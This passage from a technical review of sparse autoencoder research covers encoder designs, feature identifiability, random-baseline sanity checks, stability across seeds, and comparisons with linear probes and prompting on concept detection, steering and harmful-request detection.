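where λ controls how quickly a score falls with distance. Sparsemax subtracts the same number from every score and sets negative results to zero, choosing the number so that the results add up to 1. Scores of −0.2, −0.6 and −2, for example, become 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The number of active latents can therefore vary between activations. SpaDE detected both kinds of two-dimensional cluster perfectly. On DINOv2 activations from ten classes of photographs, with 200 latents, it had the best detectors for every class, and a few were perfect.

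SpaDE assumes that distance separates concepts, which can fail when concepts combine. If its prototypes are at the French, law and Quebec activations, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6), a French legal text at (1, 1) is closest to Quebec, so the Quebec latent is the most active. A fourth prototype at (1, 1) would fix this, but it would represent the combination instead of French and law separately, and the number of possible combinations grows very quickly with the number of concepts. Hindupur and colleagues studied only concepts that exclude one another, so their experiments don't show whether SpaDE can separate concepts that are present together, as dictionary learning is meant to do. They present SpaDE as an example of fitting an encoder to the data, not as the best encoder for every purpose.

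*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) uses latents with curved receptive fields. The simplest latent squares its inner product with the activation, (w · y)², so it responds equally to a direction and its opposite. A latent that takes a weighted sum of several squares can have an ellipsoid as its boundary and can represent a feature that spans several dimensions. Combining squares lowered reconstruction error in language models. But autoencoders with different geometric assumptions learned different dictionaries, even though those dictionaries covered the same subspace of the activations, so the choice of features came partly from the assumptions.

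### When the data determine the features

Two autoencoders with the same design can learn different features. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting keeps early features general but doesn't guarantee that they will reappear in another training run. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) study when separate runs would learn the same features. They call an autoencoder nearly identifiable if independent runs on unlimited data give almost the same atoms and codes, apart from their order and signs. This is a weaker requirement than finding the network's true features, but researchers can test it without knowing what those features are. If two runs find different features, at least one of them must have missed the true ones.

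Nelson and colleagues prove that even when the atoms are stable, for some dictionaries any continuous encoder has an alternative that reconstructs the data just as accurately but activates different latents on some inputs. This can happen when an input has two exact codes, as the French legal text does in the three-atom example.

Compressed sensing rules this out with the restricted isometry property, which requires that

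(1 − δ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Dx‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖x‖²

for every sufficiently sparse code x. When δ is small, any small set of atoms is nearly orthogonal, so different sparse codes can't give the same activation. Checking every set of atoms is impractical. Nelson and colleagues check only sets that occur in the data, by combining the atoms used for one activation with those used for another. They prove that two autoencoders will nearly agree if both meet this condition, both have low error on almost every activation, and the data contain varied enough combinations of features. Their disagreement shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does.

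To meet these conditions, they changed TopK to allow negative coefficients, added a penalty for atoms that overlap when active together, and replaced the one-pass encoder with a five-step one. All dictionaries had 4,096 atoms. The table gives the reconstruction error and the overlap between the latents that two runs activate, where 1 means both runs activate exactly the same latents. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above.

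| Version | Artificial data: error | Artificial data: overlap | Pythia-160M: error | Pythia-160M: overlap | DINOv2: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.113 | 0.166 | 0.398 | 0.519 |
| Negative coefficients | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.177 | 0.631 | 0.524 |
| Overlap penalty | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.179 | 0.526 | 0.585 |
| Five-step encoder | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.148 | 0.375 | 0.356 |

On artificial data, the full method was almost perfectly stable, but about half of the artificial coefficients were negative, and ordinary TopK could not match those. On real activations, the five-step encoder had the lowest error and the least stable codes. Two of its runs shared about 22 of their 40 active latents (an overlap of 0.375), compared with about 31 for the version whose only change was to allow negative coefficients.

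Nelson and colleagues attribute the result to difficulties in training the five-step encoder, not to its flexibility. The result doesn't contradict their theorem, which guarantees close agreement only when reconstruction is nearly perfect, and errors of 0.15 are far from that. But it shows that lower error can come with less reproducible features. They kept the dictionary size fixed, so their experiments don't show whether larger dictionaries would be more or less stable.

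### Training a language model around labelled concepts

All these methods look for features in a network after training. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) instead build concepts into the model itself. Their team at the company Guide Labs extracted hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents and merged them into over 33,000 concepts. They then trained a model to label text with these concepts and used it to label more than a trillion tokens.

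The language model Steerling-8B has a concept module just before the layer that produces its predictions. The module adds up contributions from separate concepts, so researchers can calculate exactly how much each one raised or lowered the score of a possible token. They can also strengthen or suppress a concept directly. The module contains 4% of the model's parameters, and this share would fall in larger models.

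To measure the effect of scale, Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the module across a thousandfold range of compute. They used both ordinary language models, which predict the next token, and diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens. They tracked four measures of interpretability:

- how accurately the model predicts which concepts are present
- how cleanly it separates labelled concepts from other information
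- how much of its prediction comes through concepts and not through the remaining, unexplained part
- how closely its internal vectors for concepts match their human-readable labels

All four improved with compute for both kinds of model. Trends fitted to small models predicted three of the four closely for Steerling-8B, and its loss to within 0.11 nats, the natural-logarithm unit of loss. The module shifted the scaling exponents slightly, and Madsen and colleagues found no sign that the penalty for using it grew with scale. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much training compute.

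These trends differ from the scaling laws for autoencoders because the models are trained directly for the properties being measured. A model trained on concept labels should get better at predicting them as it grows, just as it gets better at predicting text. The results show that large models can learn to use a supplied set of concepts with little loss in performance, but they don't show that the features of ordinary models become easier to find as those models grow.

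The method also builds in specific concepts, the practice Sutton most directly criticises. It partly avoids his objection by collecting the concepts automatically from a huge number of documents, so the list isn't limited to what a few researchers thought of. But the list is still fixed before training, and the model can learn useful concepts that aren't on it. Researchers would need another method to interpret those concepts and any model trained without the module.

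## Random and frozen features as a control

A benchmark score is hard to judge without knowing the score of a dictionary that has learned nothing. To estimate this baseline, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, fixed parts of an autoencoder at random values and trained the rest. Other researchers have trained ordinary autoencoders on networks with random weights, or compared autoencoders that differ only in their random starting point. These controls matter for claims about scaling because a score that rises with dictionary size is poor evidence of better features if it also rises for random features.

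### Recovering 3,200 known features

Korznikov and colleagues first used artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the true features and switched each one on independently, with 20 active on average. They then trained TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU autoencoders, the last of which uses a ReLU encoder with a learned threshold for each latent. All four had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, matching the number of true features and the average number active.

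When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had an atom with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

In a more realistic test, the most common features were active in about one in 16 activations and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them common ones.

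These percentages give rare and common features equal weight. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. An autoencoder that found exactly that 43% would miss over half of the features, but a typical activation would contain none of the missing ones. Explained variance can therefore be high while most of the rare features are missing.

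TopK's success in the first test shows that the problem can be solved, and that the sparsity rule can determine whether an autoencoder solves it. TopK uses exactly 20 latents for every activation, while the other three only have to average 20. Korznikov and colleagues think the stricter rule allows fewer wrong solutions. That rule doesn't describe the data any better, since the true number of active features typically varied by four or five from one activation to the next.

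The test has unusually many active features for its number of dimensions, though. By a rule of thumb from compressed sensing, K log(N/K), finding 20 active features among 3,200 takes about 101 dimensions, and the test had only 100. For the sizes used later for Gemma, 160 active features among 73,728, the same rule requires about 980 dimensions, and 2,304 are available.

Training settings may also have affected the results. TopK came first again on data from SynthSAEBench, where Matryoshka came last of the four. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's own tests on that data, which didn't include TopK, Matryoshka had the best F1. The two studies used different measures and settings, so it is unclear how much of TopK's lead would remain if someone tuned each autoencoder separately.

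### Three ways to freeze an autoencoder

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues used two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B. They trained each autoencoder on 500 million tokens, with 32 latents per dimension. Alongside it they trained three restricted versions on the same data:

- With a frozen decoder, the atoms keep their random starting directions and only the encoder and the constants learn.
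- With a softly frozen decoder, the atoms can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
- With a frozen encoder, the encoder's rows stay random, so each latent responds to a random direction. The atoms and the activation thresholds still learn.

The abstract reports that these controls match full training on automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing, measured by RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72). The paper also gives explained variance, at 0.79 against 0.85. The control scores don't all come from the same control. The table averages results over three training runs for BatchTopK autoencoders with an L0 of 160 at layer 12 of Gemma.

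| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Softly frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The frozen decoder produced the 0.69 for probing, and the softly frozen decoder produced the other three figures, although the main text gives its interpretability score as 0.88. No single control came close to full training on every metric. The frozen decoder's atoms weren't fully random, because Korznikov and colleagues drew them from a distribution with the same covariance as Gemma's activations. With uniformly random atoms, explained variance was only 0.43.

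The RAVEL editing scores understate the gap between frozen decoders and full training. Half of the score is for leaving other attributes alone, so an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. Above that baseline, the frozen decoder gained about a quarter as much as full training did. At layer 19, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the test could barely detect any editing. On Llama, one frozen decoder explained none of the variance and probed at chance, yet scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for full training.

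Probing with one latent gives only weak evidence because the scores are noisy. Chanin estimates that two single scores on this test must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, and full training beat the frozen decoder by 0.029. With five latents, the threshold is 0.012 and the gap was 0.052, which is much stronger evidence.

Korznikov and colleagues also ran significance tests across models, layers and controls. Full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each version had only three runs, so the non-significant comparisons are weak evidence that there was no difference.

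The interpretability and probing scores use only the encoder's output, and both decoder controls leave the encoder free to learn, so freezing the decoder is the wrong control for these scores. Freezing the encoder is a better control. The frozen encoder did worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7 for interpretability, on a test where guessing gets 0.5.

Still, 0.64 is a surprisingly high probing score for latents that respond to random directions. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance, and the test picks the best match. A larger dictionary makes a good chance match more likely. OpenAI's test of 61 classification tasks, on which larger GPT-2 dictionaries generally did better, also picks the best latent for each task, so part of that improvement could be due to chance. Korznikov and colleagues used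 only one dictionary size per model, so we can't tell from their results how large that part is.

### How much a softly frozen atom can learn

An atom that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can still change a lot. Let w be the starting direction and f a feature direction at right angles to it, both of unit length. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions are nearly at right angles, so this is close to the typical case. The atom can move to 0.8w + 0.6f, which has unit length and a cosine similarity of 0.6 with f. A random atom's similarity with f would typically be about 0.02.

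Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any atom being able to align exactly with a given feature is around 10⁻³¹⁶. This is true, but every atom can still partly align with any feature, and their own results suggest that the atoms do. The table covers the same Gemma layer, with all atoms starting in uniformly random directions. "Learned part" is the largest share of the new direction f that an atom may contain, which is 0.6 in the example.

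| Minimum similarity to start | Learned part | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

The first small movement of the atoms makes the most difference, raising explained variance from 43% to 69% and more than doubling the editing score's distance from 0.5. The softly frozen decoder is therefore closer to a constrained trained dictionary than to a random one, so its good editing score doesn't show that random atoms are good enough. Probing scores, however, hardly depend on how far the atoms can move, which supports the complaint that probing can't show whether the atoms are right.

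Korznikov and colleagues chose this control because they noticed that atoms move little early in training. After 5% of training, a JumpReLU autoencoder explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, while most of its atoms were still close to where they started. They suspect that much of an autoencoder's reconstruction comes from small adjustments to random directions. If so, the fast early gains in explained variance are a poor indicator of when features form. OpenAI's largest GPT-4 dictionary began to develop the features for its classification tasks only after about 10 billion tokens, 20 times as many as Korznikov and colleagues used. Nobody has reported how the frozen controls compare after that much training.

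The first version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, from February 2026, concluded that current autoencoders "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The revised version draws a weaker conclusion, that current measures can't certify that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features, and calls this a critique of evaluation rather than a verdict on autoencoders. The experiments support the later conclusion much better. Chanin, whose audit also found serious faults in these measures, cites the study as complementary.

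### Autoencoders trained on random networks

Another control randomises the network that the autoencoder is meant to explain, rather than the autoencoder itself. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. In others, they kept the trained word embeddings or used the weights from before training. They also ran the trained model with a new random vector for every token, even when the same word was repeated.

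They trained TopK autoencoders on each version and had Llama 3.1 70B describe 100 latents from each. On the fuzzing test, the latents from random networks often scored about as well as those from trained ones. Only the latents from the version with a new vector for every token scored near chance.

The likely reason is that a random network still gives each word a consistent vector. An autoencoder can find latents for single words, and these are very easy to describe. In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a forum thread about the paper's first version, one commenter noted that all three random-network features shown in the appendix were of this kind. The thread also quotes a similar check from Anthropic's 2023 paper, in which a one-layer model with random weights produced many single-token features and others that the researchers couldn't make sense of.

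Heap and colleagues found the same difference when they measured the variety of tokens that activated each latent. In trained networks, this variety increased with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In random networks, it was generally lower and did not increase. The autoencoders had found different kinds of features in trained and random networks, but the interpretability score did not reflect this difference.

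The most awkward result for scaling is that interpretability scores rose with model size for random networks as well as trained ones, and the gap between them was narrower in the larger models. The dictionaries also grew with the models, since each had 64 latents per dimension. Heap and colleagues suspect that latents in a larger dictionary are more specific, which makes them easier to describe. SAEBench found that larger dictionaries usually score better on interpretability, but this result would need the same random-network control before it could count as evidence of better features.

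### Different seeds, different features

If an autoencoder finds features that belong to the network, a second run from another random start should find them too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with about 32,000 latents on Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They paired the latents one to one and counted a pair as shared if both its atoms and its encoder rows had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared, and only 30% were shared between autoencoders with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B.

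Even with nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Shared latents had better descriptions on average, but many unshared ones were also easy to interpret, so a single run misses interpretable features that another would find.

These numbers are a problem for anyone who wants a complete list of a network's features, but they are also evidence against the idea that trained dictionaries are little better than random ones. Two sets of random atoms in hundreds of dimensions would have essentially no pairs with a similarity as high as 0.7, so a feature that reappears after training from a different initialization must get its direction from the activations.

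Features that recur across runs could still come from the text rather than from anything the network learned. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a GPT-2 that had random weights. Few of its features recurred in other runs, while a large share of the trained GPT-2's did. Automated interpretability scores could be high for both models, so reproducibility was better at telling them apart.

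Their main experiment used 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents on the trained GPT-2. They required only the atoms to match, a looser rule than Paulo and Belrose's. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing a set of stable features damaged both reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

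Scaling affects this stability in several ways:

| What increases | Effect on stability |
|---|---|
| Training tokens | More features shared. The unstable share falls, then levels off near 8% at 10 billion tokens |
| Dictionary size | Smaller share of features shared |
| Latents per activation (k) | Less stable. Raising k from 32 to 80 increases the unstable share from 5% to 12% |

As the last row shows, raising k lowered reproducibility, but it also increased explained variance from 86% to 90%. Paulo and Belrose found the same effect of k on Pythia.

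To explain why more training stops helping, Gerasimov and colleagues point out that the space spanned by unstable features recurs across runs, even though the individual features don't. They reproduced this with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, placing 20 of the features in a single plane. Autoencoders found the other 80 in nearly every run, but found a typical feature in the plane only about a quarter of the time. Many different sets of learned features can cover a plane about equally well, and which set an autoencoder learns depends on its random start. More data of the same kind won't change that. A further assumption might, though it could also lead to the wrong features.

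The autoencoder's design also had a large effect. At a similar L0, a ReLU autoencoder had almost no unstable features, but it explained only 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK. TopK's lower stability is odd, because it had recovered much more of Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data than its rivals. Those artificial features pointed in independent random directions, whereas real features may cluster in planes and other small subspaces.

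Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from many runs, kept those that recurred most often, and briefly trained a new dictionary of the usual size from them. This dictionary was more stable than an ordinary one and explained nearly as much variance. Using compute for repeated runs may therefore improve stability in a way that a single longer run does not.

### Whether matching features have the same effect

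Two features can point in the same direction but be active on different inputs, so *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) compared their effects. Li removed a feature from a layer of an image model, separately removed its closest match in another seed's autoencoder, and measured how each removal changed the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

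| Model and layer | Latents | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% |

None of the 3,200 pairs passed in any of these settings when the second autoencoder had a frozen random decoder. This separation is much clearer than the one Korznikov and colleagues found with the standard measures, but geometry almost guarantees it. Removing a feature subtracts a multiple of its atom, and a random atom is nearly at right angles to the trained one, so the two changes start out in unrelated directions. Li also tried a more demanding control, pairing trained features with each other at random, and again no pair passed.

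Li also tested DINOv2's layer 11 with 6,144 latents while developing the method. Doubling the dictionary cut the share of pairs that passed from 70% to 41%, but raised the number of features with a working match from about 2,150 to about 2,490. That increase fits Peng and colleagues' view that common features persist as dictionaries grow, though the 3,072 extra latents added only about 340 such features. Li trained on only 4,000 images, and since longer training made features more reproducible in language models, a larger dataset might increase the gain.

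## Simple supervised methods against autoencoders on practical tasks

Random controls test whether a benchmark score is meaningful. Researchers can also test autoencoders on a practical task, such as detecting harmful requests, and compare them with simpler methods. Three groups did this in early 2025, and in most of their tests autoencoders did worse than simple methods that learn from labelled examples. One of the groups, at Google DeepMind, then gave autoencoder research a lower priority.

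### Finding a direction from labelled examples

Suppose a researcher wants to detect French text and has activations from French and non-French texts. A linear probe scores each activation y as w · y + b, and training fits w and b to the labels.

The difference of means needs no training. The researcher averages the activations of the French texts and subtracts the average of the others:

w = mean(y⁺) − mean(y⁻)

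The quality of a direction found by subtracting average activations depends on the choice of examples. In the three-atom example, a French text that isn't legal has the activation (1, 0), a French legal text (1, 1), a legal text in another language (0, 1), and a text with neither feature (0, 0). With one text of each kind, the French texts average (1, 0.5) and the others (0, 0.5), so the difference is (1, 0), the correct direction for French. But if every French text in the sample is legal and none of the others are, the difference is (1, 1), which mixes French with law.

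Researchers can also steer a model with such a direction by adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model generates text. They can do the same with an autoencoder's atom.

Prompting uses text instead of activations. To detect a concept, the researcher asks a language model whether the text contains it. To steer a model, the researcher adds an instruction to its input, such as an order to mention baseball in every answer.

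### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 methods on detection, steering or both. The tests covered two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts were published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so each concept came with a latent that supposedly represented it. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 training texts that expressed it, and the Gemma model under test wrote 72 ordinary ones. The evaluation texts included harder cases, in which a word related to the concept appeared in an unrelated sense.

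The detection score is the AUROC, the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher score than a text without it. Random guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives zero.

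| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (finetuning a small set of added weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder, latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder, latent chosen using the labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
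| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

The autoencoder's poor detection score came mostly from testing the wrong latents. When Wu and colleagues used the training labels to choose a latent, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, almost matching the score for difference of means. They acknowledge that the published descriptions often cover single tokens and leave out more abstract concepts, so a dictionary can contain a good detector that nobody can find by reading the descriptions.

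The test was also fairly easy, since a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote most of the negative ones, so a supervised method could learn to recognise which model wrote an example in addition to the concept. The harder negative examples limit this advantage, because GPT-4o-mini wrote those too.

Scores varied more on steering than on detection, and training on labels alone wasn't enough to steer well. The linear probe was one of the best detectors but steered worse than the autoencoder. The difference of means steered modestly better than the autoencoder, winning on 59% of concepts with ties counted as half a win. ReFT-r1, whose training rewards successful steering, scored more than twice as high as either the difference of means or the autoencoder, but still far below prompting.

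Wu and colleagues used dictionaries of about 16,000 latents for Gemma-2-2B and 131,000 for Gemma-2-9B. In steering, the autoencoder scored 0.07 below the difference of means on both models. In detection, it scored 0.20 below on the smaller model and 0.29 below on the larger, but these gaps fell to 0.03 and 0.02 when they used labels to choose the latent. These results don't suggest that larger dictionaries help much, but the language model changed along with the dictionary. The Gemma-2-2B autoencoders were also trained on the base model but tested on the instruction-tuned version.

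Supervised methods can also cover many concepts. Wu and colleagues generated training data for about 0.8 cents per concept, and later built supervised dictionaries for 16,000 concepts. At that price, the data would cost about 130 dollars in total. However, they took the list of concepts from descriptions of autoencoder latents.

### Probing with scarce or unreliable data

A linear probe should be hard to beat when it has plenty of accurately labelled examples. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for conditions in which an autoencoder might help. If the autoencoder's latents already correspond to concepts, a classifier that uses a few of them should need fewer examples and be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

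They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. Most experiments used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, with Gemma Scope dictionaries of 16,000, 131,000 and one million latents. For each task, they trained a logistic regression on 16 or 128 latents, which they chose as SAEBench does for sparse probing. The competing methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks, used the original activations.

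For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues tried several methods and kept the one that did best on validation data, because picking the best autoencoder after seeing the test results would have made autoencoders look better than they are. They did this with and without autoencoders among the options and compared the test scores. With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, an autoencoder did best on validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding autoencoders slightly lowered the average test score.

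They then made the tasks harder in four ways:

| Condition | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain from adding autoencoders |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the labels flipped | Logistic regression did better on average |
| Distribution shift | Test texts translated or otherwise altered, on eight tasks | Logistic regression usually did better |

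Adding more methods to choose from can hurt performance slightly, because it increases the chance of picking one that did well on the validation data by luck. But the autoencoders also did worse in direct comparisons, so the selection procedure doesn't explain the result. Results on Llama-3.1-8B were similar with scarce data, class imbalance and label noise.

One latent shows why distribution shift was a problem. It detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 on French translations of the texts. Its description mentioned living rooms and parlours but did not indicate that the latent worked only in some languages.

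This study has the clearest test of dictionary size, because the model and layer stayed the same while the number of latents grew about sixtyfold. Size made almost no difference, and smaller dictionaries did very slightly better on average. Dictionaries with a higher L0 did better. Larger GPT-2 dictionaries generally did better on OpenAI's classification test, but that test used only the best single latent for each task. A probe with many latents can combine several narrow ones to cover a broad concept, so it may gain less from a larger dictionary.

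Newer designs didn't help much either. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight types of autoencoder, from the original ReLU version to Matryoshka, using SAEBench's dictionaries of 16,000 latents for Gemma-2-2B. The newer types scored slightly better on average, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

Autoencoders looked more promising in some early tests, where their probe could use the highest value of each latent anywhere in the text while the ordinary probe saw only the last token. The autoencoder probe won on 19.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.2% when both used the last token. But when Kantamneni and colleagues added a probe that learns which tokens to attend to, the autoencoder's share fell to 8.7%. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they write that they "really wanted SAEs to win", but that promising results repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong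 enough baseline.

They also caution that probing is only a proxy for usefulness. Even a dictionary of the model's true features might give little advantage over a linear probe, in which case losing to the probe wouldn't show that the dictionary is wrong.

### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar test on a single safety task. The task was to detect harmful requests, even when they contained a jailbreak, which is text designed to get round a model's safety training. The training set had about 4,000 prompts. To test whether a detector could generalise, the researchers used another 3,850 prompts from different sources, with new jailbreaks. Some of these prompts looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to rewrite a dangerous question in capital letters.

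A linear probe on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B reached an AUROC above 0.999 on the new prompts. No single autoencoder latent fit the training set well. A probe using about 20 latents fit it and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but was noticeably worse on the new jailbreaks. Smith and colleagues had expected a few meaningful latents to generalise better than a probe that could use every direction.

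They suspected that the autoencoders represented conversations poorly because Gemma Scope's training data didn't include the model's own chat responses. Finetuning the autoencoders on a small amount of such data closed about half the gap to the linear probe. Retraining them from scratch on chat data was no better.

The autoencoder also lost some information the probe needed. Training a linear probe on the reconstructions instead of the original activations lowered its AUROC by only 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompts but by 0.048 on new kinds, so testing only on familiar kinds would have missed most of this drop. After finetuning, the drop on new kinds of prompts was still 0.039.

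Smith and colleagues focused on the training data and did not test whether larger dictionaries would narrow the gap. In another experiment on the same layer, they used 131,000 latents.

The comparison had one bias against autoencoders. While inspecting latents, the team noticed that one of the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and similar patterns before training the final probes, so the linear probe benefited from fixing a problem that the autoencoder had helped them find.

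Smith and colleagues suggested that the failure might have occurred because "harmful intent" isn't a simple combination of a few concepts, because the dictionary lacks the right latents, or because it represents accidental patterns just as well as important ones. They weren't sure that even an ideal autoencoder would beat the probe. They said that this result alone wouldn't have changed their plans, but that AxBench, the study by Kantamneni and colleagues and other work had also produced negative results. They still expected autoencoders to be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour. They recommended that future research address known faults, as Matryoshka autoencoders do for absorption, instead of pursuing better reconstruction at a given sparsity.

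### Choosing latents by their effect

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argues that AxBench steered with the wrong latents. A latent's description usually comes from the texts that activate it, but those texts don't show how the latent affects the output. One latent in the study was active on the word "primary". Strengthening it moderately had no useful effect, and strengthening it further made the model repeat "school". Another latent's activating tokens had no clear link to the tokens it promoted, but strengthening it produced fluent text about hair.

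To find latents of the second kind, they first list the 20 tokens that a latent's atom promotes most directly. They then strengthen the latent while the model continues the phrase "In my experience," and compute

P = (1 − r/|V|) p

where p and r are the probability and rank of the highest-ranked token on the list, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is the increase in P caused by strengthening the latent. It needs no labelled data. High scores were rare in early layers and much more common in the last third of the model, and few latents had both a high output score and a clear link to their input.

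They developed the method on dictionaries of 16,000 latents, then applied it to AxBench's pairs of concepts and latents for Gemma-2-9B. The table compares their steering scores with those from AxBench.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, AxBench's result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder, repeated without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Autoencoder, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
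| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe the improvement over AxBench as two- to threefold, but part of it appeared in their own repeat, before they selected any latents. They suggest that different instructions or an inconsistent judge could explain this part. Compared with the repeat, selecting latents raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31.

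Selecting latents also removes concepts from the test. Across all layers, even a threshold of 0.01 excluded about 60% of the sampled latents, though it probably excludes fewer in late layers. The scores for ReFT-r1, LoRA and prompting cover all of AxBench's concepts, including those whose latents failed the threshold. Filtering helps with finding a latent that steers well, but not with steering a particular concept whose latent fails the threshold.

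In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied to AxBench more directly by replacing the descriptions with labels from people. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each tag, they looked for a latent that was often active in posts with the tag and rarely active in others. They dropped rare tags and latents with very low output scores, and kept the 50 best matches. They tested dictionaries of 131,000 latents at two layers of Gemma-2-9B, including one layer they had not used to tune the method.

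On several forums, these latents steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Prompting was still better. The output score contributed little, so matching latents to human labels was enough to find ones that affected the model's writing. Varying the dictionaries' sparsity made little difference, and the paper doesn't compare dictionary sizes.

The match with LoRA is less certain than it looks, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts. Prompting scored higher when Jørgensen and Hansen switched to the simpler forum tags, and LoRA might have too. They also tested only the best matches, whereas AxBench sampled latents without checking their descriptions. Their result shows that some latents steer well, but not how many.

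More recent research also uses supervision to search the dictionary. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the latents most strongly associated with a behaviour aren't always the best for steering it. Latents whose atoms point in a similar direction to a linear probe often work about as well, so a probe can help find candidates that the usual statistics miss.

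### Labels are not the same as design

Labels help when someone already knows which concept to look for. They also help autoencoders. In AxBench, using labels to choose a latent removed about nine tenths of the detection gap between autoencoders and supervised methods. When both methods use labels, the comparison is between a direction trained for the task and the best direction that the autoencoder happened to learn.

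This doesn't mean that hand-designed methods beat scaled ones, because comparing a probe with an autoencoder changes the labels, the training objective and the amount of compute all at once. A linear probe also has a simpler design than an autoencoder, and its user supplies the concept and the examples, but not a theory of how the network arranges its features. Supervision can also be scaled up, since a language model can write the examples for thousands of concepts.

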